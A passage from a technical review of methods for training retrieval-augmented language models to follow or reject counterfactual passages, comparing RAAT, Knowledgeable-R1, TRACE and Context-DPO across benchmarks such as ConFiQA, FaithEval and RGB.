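Adding counterfactual and other noisy inputs to the training set, each with the true answer as its target, raised the counterfactual score by 14 points over training on gold passages. RAAT's selection of the hardest input and its noise classifier added only three more points. Without the classifier, RAAT still scored 81.2.

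Every test condition included the gold passage, which contains the true answer, so a RAAT model never had to reject a false passage that stood alone. The 82.1 percent measures how well the model chooses between a true passage and a false one. It does not measure what the model would do with only the edited Warsaw Pact passage. Hong and colleagues' tests must have included some questions with only false answers in the input, but they did not report these separately.

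### Does this training still help stronger models?

In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that the gains on FiD, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 carry over to newer models. They trained older and newer models with RAAT, with another method that evens out performance across kinds of input, and with much simpler strategies, such as pairing each question with a passage picked at random from the search results. Averaged over four question sets, training with random passages beat RAAT by 0.5 points on Llama 2 7B (41.1 percent to 40.6) and by 4 points on Llama 3 8B (48.3 to 44.3).

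Ding and colleagues conclude that complex robustness training helps less as models improve. They report that the gap between the best and worst training strategies shrank from 16.0 to 10.9 points between the two Llama models. In the average scores from the same table, the gap shrank less, from 11.1 to 7.8 points. Ding and colleagues suggest that newer models are already more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, and that they learn to attend to the right passage even from simple training.

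However, their test questions came with ordinary search results, and none included a deliberately falsified passage. A stronger model may be better at finding the one useful passage among four useless ones, but reading skill does not reveal which of two equally relevant and well-written passages is false. The study therefore weakens the case for RAAT as a general remedy for noisy retrieval but provides little evidence about its reject labels.

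### Rewarding the remembered answer

When the only passage is false, the model has to recall the true answer from memory. Reinforcement learning then has CANOE's limitation in reverse. A model that sees the false passage may almost never give the true answer, so training has few correct answers to reinforce.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), which its authors revised in 2026, gets around the problem by collecting the true answer before the model sees the passage. The method, Knowledgeable-R1, trains on ConFiQA among other datasets. Bi and colleagues had built ConFiQA to make models follow edited passages. Here half the passages are true and half are false, and the reward always goes to the true answer. For each question, training proceeds as follows:

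1. The model answers the question 16 times without a passage.
2. The model answers it 16 times with the passage.
3. The program takes the answers from step 1 and computes how probable the model finds each of them with the passage in the input. The model writes nothing new at this point.
4. The program gives each answer a reward for matching the true one and works out its advantage, which is how far the reward lies above or below that of comparable answers.
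5. The update makes answers with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable.

The advantage of an answer with reward $R$ is

$$\frac{R - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}},$$

where the mean and the standard deviation come from a comparison group. A local advantage compares an answer only with others produced in the same way. A global advantage compares it with a pool that holds the answers from step 2 and the re-scored memory answers from step 3. Answers written without a passage get a local advantage, re-scored memory answers get a global one, and answers written with the passage get the sum of both. The extra term is meant to preserve a preference for the passage, since retrieved text is usually more up to date than memory.

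A small example uses the edited Warsaw Pact passage, with four answers written without it and four with it. Without the passage, three answers are "Hungary" and one is "Poland". With it, one is "Hungary" and three are "Russia". Half the answers in the pool are right, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the global advantage is $+1$ for each "Hungary" and $-1$ for everything else. Three of the four correct answers came from memory. The update raises their probability with the false passage present, which is the behaviour the reject label is meant to teach. Even if all four answers written with the passage had been "Russia", the pool would still have held three correct answers to reinforce.

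Now suppose the passage is true, all four answers written with it are right, and memory is right only once. Five of the eight answers in the pool are correct. The global advantage is about $+0.77$ for a right answer and $-1.29$ for a wrong one, so the three wrong memory answers would teach the model to stop using its memory whenever a passage is present. To prevent this, Knowledgeable-R1 multiplies the negative advantages of re-scored memory answers by a factor $\beta$ between 0.01 and 1. Let $P$ be the total of the positive advantages of memory answers in a batch and $N$ the size of the total of the negative ones. Because the advantages in each pool sum to zero, the paper's rule for setting the factor reduces to

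$$\beta = \frac{2P}{N} - 1,$$

cut off at 0.01 and 1. In a batch like the false-passage example, $P = 3$ and $N = 1$, so $\beta$ is 1 and the penalty applies in full. In a batch like the true-passage example, $P \approx 0.77$ and $N \approx 3.87$, so $\beta$ drops to 0.01 and the penalty nearly disappears. In one ConFiQA run the factor reached 0.01 within eight training steps. At that setting, correct memory answers count in full and wrong ones hardly at all, which tilts the training towards memory by design.

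An answer from memory earns a reward only if it is true. Suppose the correct answer is "Hungary", but the model recalls "Poland" and the passage says "Russia". Every reward is then zero, so the model doesn't change. Training it to imitate a written label that rejects the passage would instead push it to answer "Hungary", which it could not have got from its memory or the passage.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, make this condition explicit in a method called TRACE, which returns to written targets. They first ask the model each question without a passage. They label an example "external" if only the passage supports the true answer, "internal" if only the model's memory does, and "both" if the two agree on it. They drop the example if neither has the true answer. They then have the model debate its answer with a larger critic model while a third model judges,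 and they collect the wrong answers that come up. For each successive word piece of a wrong answer, they add a loss of $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that piece. If "Russia" is a single piece with a probability of 0.3, the loss is 0.36, and it falls to 0.11 as the probability falls to 0.1. Context-DPO trains the model in the opposite direction, making "Hungary" less likely on the same kind of passage.

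Knowledgeable-R1 made its largest gains on false passages. The table gives exact-match percentages for Knowledgeable-R1 and TRACE in other conditions. "Reinforcement learning with passages" is the same kind of training as Knowledgeable-R1, but without the memory answers. The true-context column averages three ConFiQA sets, the self-conflicting column mixes true and false ConFiQA passages, and the irrelevant column uses a Chinese pharmacists' examination with passages mostly unrelated to the question.

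| Model and method | True context | Self-conflicting | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no passage | 28.0 | 29.7 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 68.8 | 59.5 | 62.2 |
| – reinforcement learning with passages | 78.3 | 75.3 | 66.5 |
| – Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 67.6 |
| – TRACE | 89.6 | 90.6 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no passage | 31.8 | 32.1 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 67.8 | 61.2 | 39.2 |
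| – reinforcement learning with passages | 80.1 | 76.6 | 47.6 |
| – Knowledgeable-R1 | 78.0 | 73.7 | 49.6 |
| – TRACE | 89.3 | 92.6 | 48.0 |

With true passages, Knowledgeable-R1 beat the untrained models by eight to ten points, which supports the paper's statement that accurate context keeps its full value. However, it trailed ordinary reinforcement learning by one to two points, so the memory training slightly hurt performance. Doubling the weight on answers written with the passage closed this gap on one of the sets but also reduced the model's resistance to false passages.

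With self-conflicting passages, the memory training made little difference, as one would expect if the true answer is already in the input and the task is to choose between passages. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* describes Knowledgeable-R1 as the best method on these passages for both models, but in its results ordinary reinforcement learning scored three points higher on Llama. Irrelevant passages had made both untrained models perform worse than with no passage. Knowledgeable-R1 reversed that, and it beat ordinary reinforcement learning by one to two points.

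TRACE's lead of nine points or more over every other method in the first two columns calls for caution, because part of it comes from a component that keeps the model from ending its answer early, for instance at "First" when the answer is "First Lady of the United States". An exact-match score counts such a fragment as wrong even if the model relied on the right source. Removing that component lowered TRACE's score by 4.1 points on average across six ConFiQA sets, more than removing the debates did. Huang and colleagues also probably did not rerun the older methods under their own conditions, since the scores they give for those methods match the earlier paper's to the last decimal.

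### Weighing evidence, trusting memory or spotting the edit

A model can reach "Hungary" by comparing the passages, by relying on its memory, or by noticing that the passage about Russia looks edited. All three methods get the same reward on edited passages, but spotting edits would help little against a false claim that someone wrote from scratch.

The classifier that Hong and colleagues trained cannot have worked by comparing passages, because it judges each one from vectors that the encoder computed without the others. Memory is unlikely to explain all of its success, since the reader could recall the answer to about one question in seven, yet the classifier caught nearly two thirds of the swaps. Recognising a wrong name is easier than recalling the right one, so memory may have contributed. But the swaps also left obvious mismatches in the text. One altered passage describes the "between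 1652 and 1674 Buffalo Bills season" as the club's 26th in the National Football League. Another says Patrick Denham founded Victoria's Secret with "his wife Gaye Raymond". Hong and colleagues found mismatches of this sort in 27.5 percent of the swapped passages they examined, and the Amritsar White Sox in the dataset of Ju and colleagues are another example.

The classifier's label also records whether a passage was edited, not whether it is false. If a random swap replaces "Samuel Clemens" with "Mark Twain", the passage remains true, but the classifier has to mark it as altered. Such edits can still change a model's answers. When Longpre and colleagues replaced answers with other names for the same thing, their model gave an answer matching neither name on at least 15 percent of the questions it had answered correctly before the edit.

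Hong and colleagues built a second set of false passages, MacNoise, to reduce this risk. They used GPT-4 to rewrite passages for testing and GPT-3.5 to rewrite others for training. They prompted the models to write a passage of similar length that still addressed the question but no longer supported the original answer. In the rewritten Victoria's Secret passage, John Thompson founds the company with his wife, Gaye Thompson. The researchers found no mismatches in the sample they checked.

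These smoother, machine-written passages did more harm than the name swaps. With 35 percent of passages altered, GPT-3.5 answered 16.0 percent of a 256-question sample correctly, compared with 22.7 percent with name swaps and 32.0 percent with no passages. A FiD classifier trained on machine-written falsehoods still detected them with 96 to 98 percent precision and 63 to 69 percent recall. But it improved the reader's score on Natural Questions by only 1.3 points on average, compared with 4.7 for name swaps. On TriviaQA, the average gain was 5.6 points.

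That high precision is weaker evidence of fact-checking than it appears. In MacNoise, GPT-4 wrote every altered passage, while the unaltered ones are Wikipedia text. The prompt asked for "a completely different style" from the original. Several of the printed originals also stop mid-sentence, because the retrieval system cuts Wikipedia into blocks of fixed length, while their rewritten versions end with a full stop. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising machine prose or complete final sentences. Ruling this out would require true passages that GPT-4 had also rewritten without changing their facts, and MacNoise has none.

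Another experiment by Hong and colleagues also suggests that their classifier learned to detect marks left by the alterations rather than to check claims against the facts. They trained one classifier on name swaps, one on machine-written passages and one on both, and concluded that handling both kinds of falsehood requires training on both. If the classifier had learned to check facts, the way a passage was falsified should have mattered much less. The classifier also succeeded on TriviaQA, which it had not trained on, but they had altered those passages by the same procedures, so it could have relied on the same marks. The result therefore gives little support to their view that the classifier does not depend on shortcuts.

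Models without any such training are also more likely to accept a false passage when it is well written. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, first recorded what eight language models answered from memory, then showed each model a single passage that contradicted its answer. When the researchers made the passage by swapping names, the models tended to keep their own answers, although the prompt told them to use the passage. In one example, the passage calls London the capital of the USA and places the Washington Monument there, and ChatGPT still answers "Washington D.C." When ChatGPT wrote the false passage from scratch, the models mostly accepted it. Xie and colleagues suggest that the swaps are easy to detect and ignore because they are clumsy. A model that rejects passages with swapped names may therefore still accept well-written false ones.

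Fang and colleagues checked whether their model's internal states reflect noise in the input. They took the state at the last word of each input and plotted these states in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar points close together. After RAAT training, inputs with a counterfactual passage formed a separate cluster, far from the other three kinds of input, which lay close to one another. Models trained in simpler ways showed no such separation. Fang and colleagues treat this as indirect confirmation that RAAT works.

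The plot shows that the model distinguishes these inputs, but RAAT had explicitly trained it to identify them. Of the four kinds of input, only the counterfactual one is built to contain two competing answers, so its cluster may reflect disagreement between the passages. A model that detects disagreement still has to determine which answer is correct. The distance between clusters in a t-SNE plot is also not a reliable measure of how different the inputs are.

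The evidence that Knowledgeable-R1 learns to distinguish good context from bad is mixed. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* infers that it does, because the method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by three points even when only 1 percent of the training contexts were false. But as that share rose to 50 percent, accuracy on false contexts in one multi-step ConFiQA set rose from 17 to 44 percent, which suggests that much of the resistance depends on how often the model saw false passages in training. Still, the model did not simply learn to ignore passages, since its accuracy with true ones rose slightly over the same range.

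The trained model also did not answer from memory alone. On the same set, it got 36.7 percent of the questions right with no passage and 43.9 percent right with a false one. Only one step of the reasoning in these questions is false, so the rest of the text can supply facts that the model lacks. The model therefore seems to weigh evidence within a passage to some extent. But the false step is made by swapping a name in an otherwise true description, and the paper includes no test on falsehoods written from scratch. The model may therefore also have learned to spot where the swapped name doesn't fit.

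A model that had learned to distrust edited text would make mistakes outside the laboratory. It would accept a false web page claiming that antibiotics cure influenza, because a page written from scratch need not contain any mismatched details. It would also reject a correct update to a staff directory if an office worker replaced the finance director's name but forgot to change the pronouns further down.

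## Can one model satisfy both kinds of label?

A developer may want one assistant that accepts the new finance director's name from the staff directory but rejects the web page about antibiotics and influenza. The developer could train a model on a mix of examples with follow labels and examples with reject labels. This can work only if something in the input shows which label to expect.

### The cost of contradictory labels

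Suppose a training set contains the edited Warsaw Pact passage many times, always with the same question and wording. A fraction $f$ of the copies have the follow label, Russia, and the rest have the reject label, Hungary. Because the input never changes, the model has to assign the same probabilities every time. Let $p$ be its probability for Russia and $1-p$ its probability for Hungary, since probability spent on a third answer would only raise the loss. The average loss (the cross-entropy) is then

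$$L(p) = -f\ln p - (1-f)\ln(1-p).$$

Its slope, $-f/p + (1-f)/(1-p)$, is zero at $p = f$. The model does best by copying the mixture of labels into its probabilities, and the loss at that point is

$$H(f) = -f\ln f - (1-f)\ln(1-f).$$

With $f = 0.6$, the minimum loss is $0.6 \times 0.511 + 0.4 \times 0.916 \approx 0.67$ nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). More training or a larger model cannot lower it. Raising $p$ to 0.9 increases the loss to 0.98 nats. With only one kind of label, the loss could approach zero.

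Many systems use greedy decoding, which always returns the most probable answer. Here that answer is Russia, which is wrong on the 40 percent of cases labelled Hungary. Sampling answers according to their probabilities is worse, with an error rate of $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 48$ percent.

Other training methods have the same problem. In reinforcement learning with one point for matching the label, the expected reward is $0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$, which is highest at $p = 1$. The model learns to always answer Russia, as if there were no reject labels. With preference pairs, as in Context-DPO, the loss has the same minimum of 0.67, but the outcome depends on the starting model. At the minimum, training multiplies the odds of Russia against Hungary by $(f/(1-f))^{1/\beta}$, which is $1.5^2 = 2.25$ for $\beta = 0.5$. A model that starts with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6 ends up slightly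 favouring Russia, at odds of 1.125 to 1. A model that starts at odds of 1 to 3 would still answer Hungary.

Real training sets rarely repeat one input with two labels. More often, the Warsaw Pact passage would have a follow label and another edited passage would have a reject label. A large model can memorise the label of each training passage and bring its training loss close to zero. But if nothing about a new passage predicts its label, the average loss on such passages cannot fall below $H(f)$.

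### What could separate the cases

A separating signal is anything that shows the model which label applies. A perfectly reliable signal splits the examples into a group where $f = 1$ and a group where $f = 0$. The loss floor is zero in both, so one model can satisfy every label. A less reliable signal lowers the floor, but not to zero. If nine out of ten labels in each group agree, the floor is $H(0.9) \approx 0.33$ nats and greedy decoding is wrong in 10 percent of cases.

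There are at least five candidates:

- **An instruction.** The prompt can state which source takes priority. *FutureBench* (2026), a benchmark for conflicts between passages and memory, includes a prompt with the rule "Your own knowledge takes precedence over the provided context."
- **A second passage.** If two passages disagree, the model knows that at least one is wrong, and the true answer may be in the other.
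- **The model's confidence.** This is not written in the input, but the model can derive it from the question. A rule could tell it to follow the passage only where its own memory is weak.
- **Traces of editing.** A film passage in the ConFiQA data of Bi and colleagues describes *Gully Boy* as an "American Hindi-language musical", because the edit changed the country and left the language.
- **The source.** A company's own staff directory deserves more trust on the company's staff than an anonymous web page does.

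Any of these would lower the training loss if it predicted the labels, but some would teach the model the wrong rule. Suppose a developer combines CANOE's false passages, which GPT-4o wrote from scratch and which are labeled follow, with RAAT's name swaps, which are labeled reject. The model could then predict nearly every label by accepting smooth text and rejecting clumsy text. Its loss would be low and its accuracy on held-out examples from the same two sources would be high, but it would accept any well-written falsehood, for the reasons given in the previous section.

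A model's confidence wouldn't distinguish the existing follow recipes from the reject recipes, because both use facts that models know well. Bi and colleagues chose subjects from Wikipedia's most visited pages so that models would remember the facts, yet their labels favor the passage's answer. Reject recipes that supply no gold passage also need well-known facts, since the model has to recall the true answer.

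### Where the conflict is real

The labels contradict each other only in some situations. The table compares the targets for the Warsaw Pact question when the prompt contains no rule about conflicts.

| Passages in the input | Target in follow recipes | Target in reject recipes | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited only | Russia (KAFT, Context-DPO, CANOE) | Hungary (Knowledgeable-R1, TRACE) | Yes |
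| Edited and gold | No fixed target | Hungary (RAAT) | No |
| Gold only | Hungary | Hungary | No |
| Irrelevant only | The model's own answer (KAFT) | Hungary (Knowledgeable-R1) | Only if the model's memory is wrong |

The conflict is strict in the first row. Context-DPO's input is the passage and the question. Knowledgeable-R1's prompt adds formatting instructions and a worked example, but no rule for handling a passage that contradicts the model's memory. A model trained on both would see the same kind of input with opposite targets, as in the derivation.

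The two kinds of label are compatible when the gold passage appears alongside the counterfactual one. KAFT trains a model to prefer a relevant passage over its memory, but it doesn't cover what to do when two relevant passages disagree. The RAAT label "Hungary" is consistent with KAFT because one of the passages supports it, and it is also true. One model could learn to follow a passage that stands alone and to pick the true one from a conflicting pair, though it would still need some way to pick, whether from memory, the quality of the text or the source.

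Hong and colleagues randomly altered passages, which left some inputs in their training set without a gold passage. Only those inputs contradict the recipes that train models to follow counterfactual passages.

### One recipe's lesson is the other's noise

Label noise usually means mistaken targets, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". More generally, it is any target that breaks the rule the training is meant to teach. Li and colleagues use "context noise" for examples whose target the passage does not support, and for examples that require the model to ignore a passage that implies an answer. A reject label on an edited passage that stands alone fits the second description exactly.

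They tested the effect of context noise with four training sets, none of which contained edited passages. The table shows controllability, the share of edited TriviaQA passages for which the trained model gave the passage's false answer. The noisiest set is at the top.

| Training data | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: true answer as target, even with an irrelevant passage | 15% | 37% |
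| KAFT without edited passages, simple filter | 20% | 51% |
| KAFT without edited passages, stricter filter | 33% | 54% |
| The same, with TriviaQA removed | 52% | 69% |

The filters determine which of TriviaQA's passages count as relevant. A search system had retrieved these passages, and nobody had checked whether they supported the answers. The simple filter accepts any passage that contains the answer string, even if the passage doesn't answer the question. If the answer is Hungary, for example, a passage can pass by mentioning Hungary in a sentence about something else. The stricter filter also requires that the passage share words with the question and that a model classify it as entailing the answer. Removing TriviaQA from the training data leaves three datasets with better-matched passages. The models trained on those three followed edited passages most often, even though the test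 passages came from TriviaQA.

This fits the earlier point that unsupported targets teach a model to disregard passages in general. Removing TriviaQA also changes the amount and style of the training data, but controllability rises at every step for both models.

This experiment included only the first kind of noise, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of reject labels. Reject labels would probably harm controllability more per example. An irrelevant passage with the true answer as its target only suggests that passages can be unhelpful, whereas a reject label directly penalises the model for giving the passage's answer.

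Even a few reject labels could cancel the effect of KAFT's training, because their influence depends on their share of the edited passages rather than of the whole training set. In a set of 100,000 examples, KAFT's 5 percent comes to 5,000 edited passages. If a developer added 5,000 more with reject labels, $f$ would fall to 0.5 and training would favor neither answer, even though the added passages would make up less than 5 percent of the enlarged set.

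Under the reject label, which Knowledgeable-R1 uses, "Russia" is a wrong answer that the reward should discourage, and 5,000 follow labels would all be mistakes. A filter that removes noise for one recipe would therefore remove the training signal for the other. A developer has to decide which rule the labels should express before cleaning a mixed dataset.

### ConFiQA, scored in two directions

The disagreement extends to evaluation. Bi and colleagues, who built ConFiQA, count the passage's false answer as correct. They also record how often a model gives the true answer, and treat a lower rate as better.

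Knowledgeable-R1 uses the same questions as an adversarial test. On the part of ConFiQA where every fact in a chain of two to four steps is false, *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* reports these scores for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Method | Score with false passages |
|---|---|
| Plain prompting with the passages | 8.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with passages | 19.7% |
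| No passage at all | 25.8% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 37.3% |

The paper does not specify which answers it counts as correct here, but the scores show that they are not the false passages' answers. Supplying those passages lowered the untrained model's score from 25.8 to 8.1 percent, when it would have raised the score if their answers had counted as correct. The paper also measures how closely the answers agree with the false passages and treats less agreement as better. Knowledgeable-R1 scored 0.16 on that measure, compared with 0.40 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

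The gain is larger on questions that the untrained model could answer without a passage. With the false passages, plain prompting got about 20 percent of those questions right and Knowledgeable-R1 about 80 percent. By the standard of Bi and colleagues, this increase would be a severe loss of faithfulness.

Context-DPO moves a model the other way. On the same part of ConFiQA, it raised the rate at which Qwen2 7B gave the passages' false answer from 10.0 to 54.9 percent and lowered the rate of true answers from 43.7 to 21.3 percent. The two papers used different models, prompts and rules for matching answers, so their starting figures are not comparable. The directions of change can still be compared, and they show that a change that counts as success for one method counts as failure for the other.

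The choice of scoring can even turn a ranking of models upside down. Bi and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, before any Context-DPO training, on the single-step questions:

| Model | Gives the passage's false answer | Gives the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 25.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.3% | 29.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4 | 32.6% | 38.3% |
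| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.4% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.1% | 56.7% |

Llama 2 7B ranks first in the left-hand column and last in the right-hand one, and the order is reversed for GPT-4o. Bi and colleagues concluded from the left-hand column that more advanced models tend to be less faithful to the passage. Someone worried about misinformation could look at the right-hand column, which describes the same responses, and conclude just as correctly that these models had become harder to mislead.

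A reply that reports the passage's claim and then corrects it would help the person asking in most situations. But it fails the strict rule of Bi and colleagues, as explained earlier, and it fails an exact-match rule because it contains more than the word "Hungary".

Researchers still use ConFiQA with both kinds of label. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) includes ConFiQA's edited passages and their false answers in a new benchmark, PFaithBench, as examples of passages that contain enough information to answer the question. TRACE (2026) counts the true answers as correct. A ConFiQA score therefore means little unless the paper states which answers it counted as correct.

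### FaithEval and RGB

Two other benchmarks differ in the same way, but both also include instructions for the model. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) includes a counterfactual task of about 1,000 multiple-choice questions from school science. For each question, a language model wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option. For example, one question asks why a tree branch floats on water, and the passage supports the answer that wood is magnetic. The task counts the option supported by the passage as correct, and the prompt directs the model to answer "using only the information provided in the context".

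Without a passage, GPT-4o gave the true answer to 96.3 percent of the questions. When given a passage with invented evidence, it gave the passage's answer to only 47.5 percent. People scored 95 percent on a sample of the questions, so the passages were clear enough. Ming and colleagues treat the gap as a failure of faithfulness.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) took the opposite view in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which presents RGB, a benchmark in English and Chinese. Its test of counterfactual robustness has 100 questions in each language. The researchers had ChatGPT produce questions and answers from its own knowledge, checked the answers by hand, retrieved relevant documents, and replaced the answers in those documents with false ones. In the prompt, they warn the model that the documents may contain errors and instruct it, if it finds any,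 to write "There are factual errors in the provided documents" and give the true answer.

| Model and language | True answer without documents | True answer with false documents | Responses that flagged an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, English | 89% | 9% | 8% |
| ChatGPT, Chinese | 91% | 17% | 1% |
| Qwen 7B, Chinese | 77% | 12% | 5% |

Chen and colleagues considered a model worth testing only if its accuracy without documents was above 70 percent, and only these results met that threshold. They concluded that models rely on false documents even when they can answer correctly without them and have been warned. They conceded that retrieval is not meant to correct errors in its own documents, because its premise is that the documents supply knowledge the model lacks, but they kept the test because false news is common on the internet.

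A model that always copied the passage would score close to 100 percent on FaithEval's counterfactual task and close to zero on RGB's. A model that always answered from an accurate memory would get the reverse scores. Unlike the two uses of ConFiQA, these tests do not strictly contradict each other, because a model that followed its instructions could do well on both. It would use only the passage in FaithEval and check the documents against its memory in RGB.

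Neither benchmark can show by itself whether a model does this. Each uses a single instruction in its counterfactual test, so a model may score well by following the instruction or by always favoring the source that the test rewards. The low scores are more informative because they show that the instruction didn't fully control which source the model used. In RGB, ChatGPT mostly followed the documents despite the warning, and in FaithEval, GPT-4o often departed from the passage despite the instruction to use nothing else. The two results shouldn't be compared more closely, since the models are of different generations and the claim that wood is magnetic is easier to doubt than a wrong name in a news report.

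Both standards are still in use. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trains a model with a reward based on whether the passage supports the answer, "regardless of whether it seems factually correct", and tests it on FaithEval's counterfactual task. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) uses RGB to measure how well models handle inconsistent documents. Training for either benchmark alone could easily make a model worse at the other.

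FaithEval also has a task with a third kind of target. It joins an original passage to an altered one that supports a different answer, and the prompt includes an instruction to reply "conflict" if the passages disagree. The GPT-4 models did so in about 89 percent of cases on average and Microsoft's small Phi-3 models in about 6 percent. When two passages are available, a developer can therefore ask the model to report the disagreement and avoid choosing between the follow and reject labels. However, on ordinary passages with no conflict, the instruction lowered the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 90 to 85 percent and that of GPT-4o from 85 to 83 percent.

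Making a model more suspicious of retrieved passages in general brings a similar trade-off. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) tested CDD, a method that explicitly breaks down the conflict between sources, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Compared with standard retrieval, CDD raised accuracy from 63.0 to 78.1 percent with misleading passages but lowered it from 84.9 to 67.2 percent with clean ones. On these figures, CDD gives more correct answers overall only if more than about 54 percent of the passages are misleading. The large loss on clean passages suggests that the method did not reliably tell the two kinds apart.

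### A consistent rule can still be hard to learn

One model can satisfy every label if a signal separates the two kinds, but fine-tuning may not teach the model to use that signal. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) studies this problem with hypothetical premises instead of false passages. One of its questions is "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer Italy, the model has to accept the premise but still remember that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. If the premise were about New York, the model should ignore it and answer France.

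To control what the models knew, they trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) from scratch on an artificial world. It consisted of randomly generated entities and relations, such as "entity A has relation R to entity B". They trained each model until it could combine two such facts to answer questions it had not seen. Then they fine-tuned it on questions with a premise, divided equally into three types:

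- The premise changes the first fact in the chain, as in "If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there?"
- The premise changes the second fact, as in the question about Paris and Italy.
- The premise has nothing to do with the question.

Every target followed one consistent rule, and the models had all the knowledge needed to apply it, so the loss had no floor of the kind derived above. The models still learned a shortcut first, repeating whatever entity the premise named, which is always right for the second type of question. With more training, accuracy on that type fell. Accuracy on questions with an irrelevant premise never became high, although these questions made up a third of the training examples. Yamin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the models to use a premise but not to judge when it applied.

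Another experiment tested whether fine-tuning itself damages what a model knows. The same kind of model, fine-tuned to write out the intermediate steps of ordinary two-fact questions with no premise to accept or ignore, reached 100 percent accuracy. The difficulty therefore lay in overriding some facts while keeping others.

KAFT is more encouraging, since it trained much larger models to follow relevant passages and ignore irrelevant ones in a single round of fine-tuning. One probable reason is that a model can usually tell from the text alone whether a passage answers a question. But to know whether a premise about Paris matters to a question about the Eiffel Tower, the model must first recall where the tower stands. A signal that depends on memory, such as the model's confidence, may be harder to learn than one written in the prompt.

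The experiments with commercial models only partly fit this picture. Yamin and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing gives 50 percent. When a premise contradicted what the models knew, GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5 scored close to 50 percent, and fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples helped only slightly. But some of the expected answers are debatable. One example asks whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cacti, given the premise that heavy rain makes deserts expand. With irrelevant premises, fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy but lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B, the same weakness the small transformers showed.

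The small transformers did learn to be selective when the questions with premises were part of their original training instead of a later stage. Accuracy on the worst of the three types then approached 100 percent, and it rose faster when a special marker preceded each of these questions. The marker showed only that a question contained a premise, so the model still had to use what it knew to work out whether the premise was relevant.

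## What does each label assume the user wants, and can the prompt say so?

An instruction in the prompt is the most direct way to signal whether the model should follow or reject a counterfactual passage. To write one, a developer has to know what the user is asking for, and the wording of a question often doesn't make that clear.

### Two requests in the same words

An editor checking a draft article might ask an assistant, "In which country did Warsaw Pact officials meet to dissolve the alliance?" to find out what the draft says. A student revising for an exam might ask the same question to find out what happened in 1991. If the model is given the edited passage in both cases, the editor needs the answer "Russia" and the student needs "Hungary".

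Zahraei and colleagues make a similar distinction. They expect a model to be faithful when a user asks it to "summarize what this document claims", but not when a user asks "should I drink bleach?" Both kinds of request can occur in one conversation. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who supplies a newspaper opinion piece and asks for its main argument, then for criticisms of that argument. The model has to base the summary on the article but draw largely on outside information for the criticisms, since an opinion piece can present misleading claims as established fact.

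For some requests, the fitting label is clear:

| Request | What settles the answer | Label that fits a false passage |
|---|---|---|
| "Summarise this article." | The article | Follow |
| "What notice period does this contract set?" | The contract | Follow |
| "Who wins the war in this novel?" | The novel | Follow |
| "Do antibiotics cure influenza?", typed into a web-search assistant | The facts | Reject |

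Contracts are unusual because signing one makes its terms binding. If a tenancy agreement sets a notice period of 45 days, a model that gives a more common figure from memory misreports the contract and is usually also wrong about how much notice is required. If the law overrides the clause, 45 days is still the right answer to "What notice period does this contract set?" but may be the wrong answer to "How much notice do I have to give?"

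Fiction is simpler because a novel in which Germany wins the Second World War isn't meant as a factual account. A model that corrects the plot has misunderstood the task. But if a reader asks whether a siege in the novel really happened, the question is about the real world, and the model can't rely on the novel to answer it.

When a user asks an open web question, such as whether antibiotics cure influenza, they usually haven't chosen the page that the search returns and may never look at it. They are therefore asking about the treatment itself, and the page matters only as evidence.

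Other requests remain ambiguous. If someone attaches a charity's report and asks, "How many people did the flood displace?", they could want the report's figure or the best available figure, and they may not have considered that the two could differ. "What does the research show about this diet?" is also ambiguous, since the user could want a summary of the retrieved studies or a judgement about the diet.

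An employee who asks a company assistant for the finance director's name also wants the truth. The follow label still fits, because the staff directory is probably right and the model's memory may be out of date. A follow label can therefore be justified either because the user wants a report of what the document says, or because the user wants the truth and the document is the better source. The legal summary that Si and colleagues describe is an example of the first reason, and the list of corrections that Li and colleagues propose is an example of the second. Both reasons give the same target on an edited passage, but only the first would still justify it if the user learned that the passage was false.

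The questions in the training sets mostly sound like questions about the world. For example, Context-DPO asks who heads the state where Bobby Moore holds citizenship, rather than whom the passage names. Without an instruction, this wording gives little reason to think the user wants a report of what the passage says, so the follow label depends on trusting the passage. The reject label teaches a model to replace a document's claim with the true one, which is a mistake if the user wanted to know what the document says.

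### Summaries that correct the document

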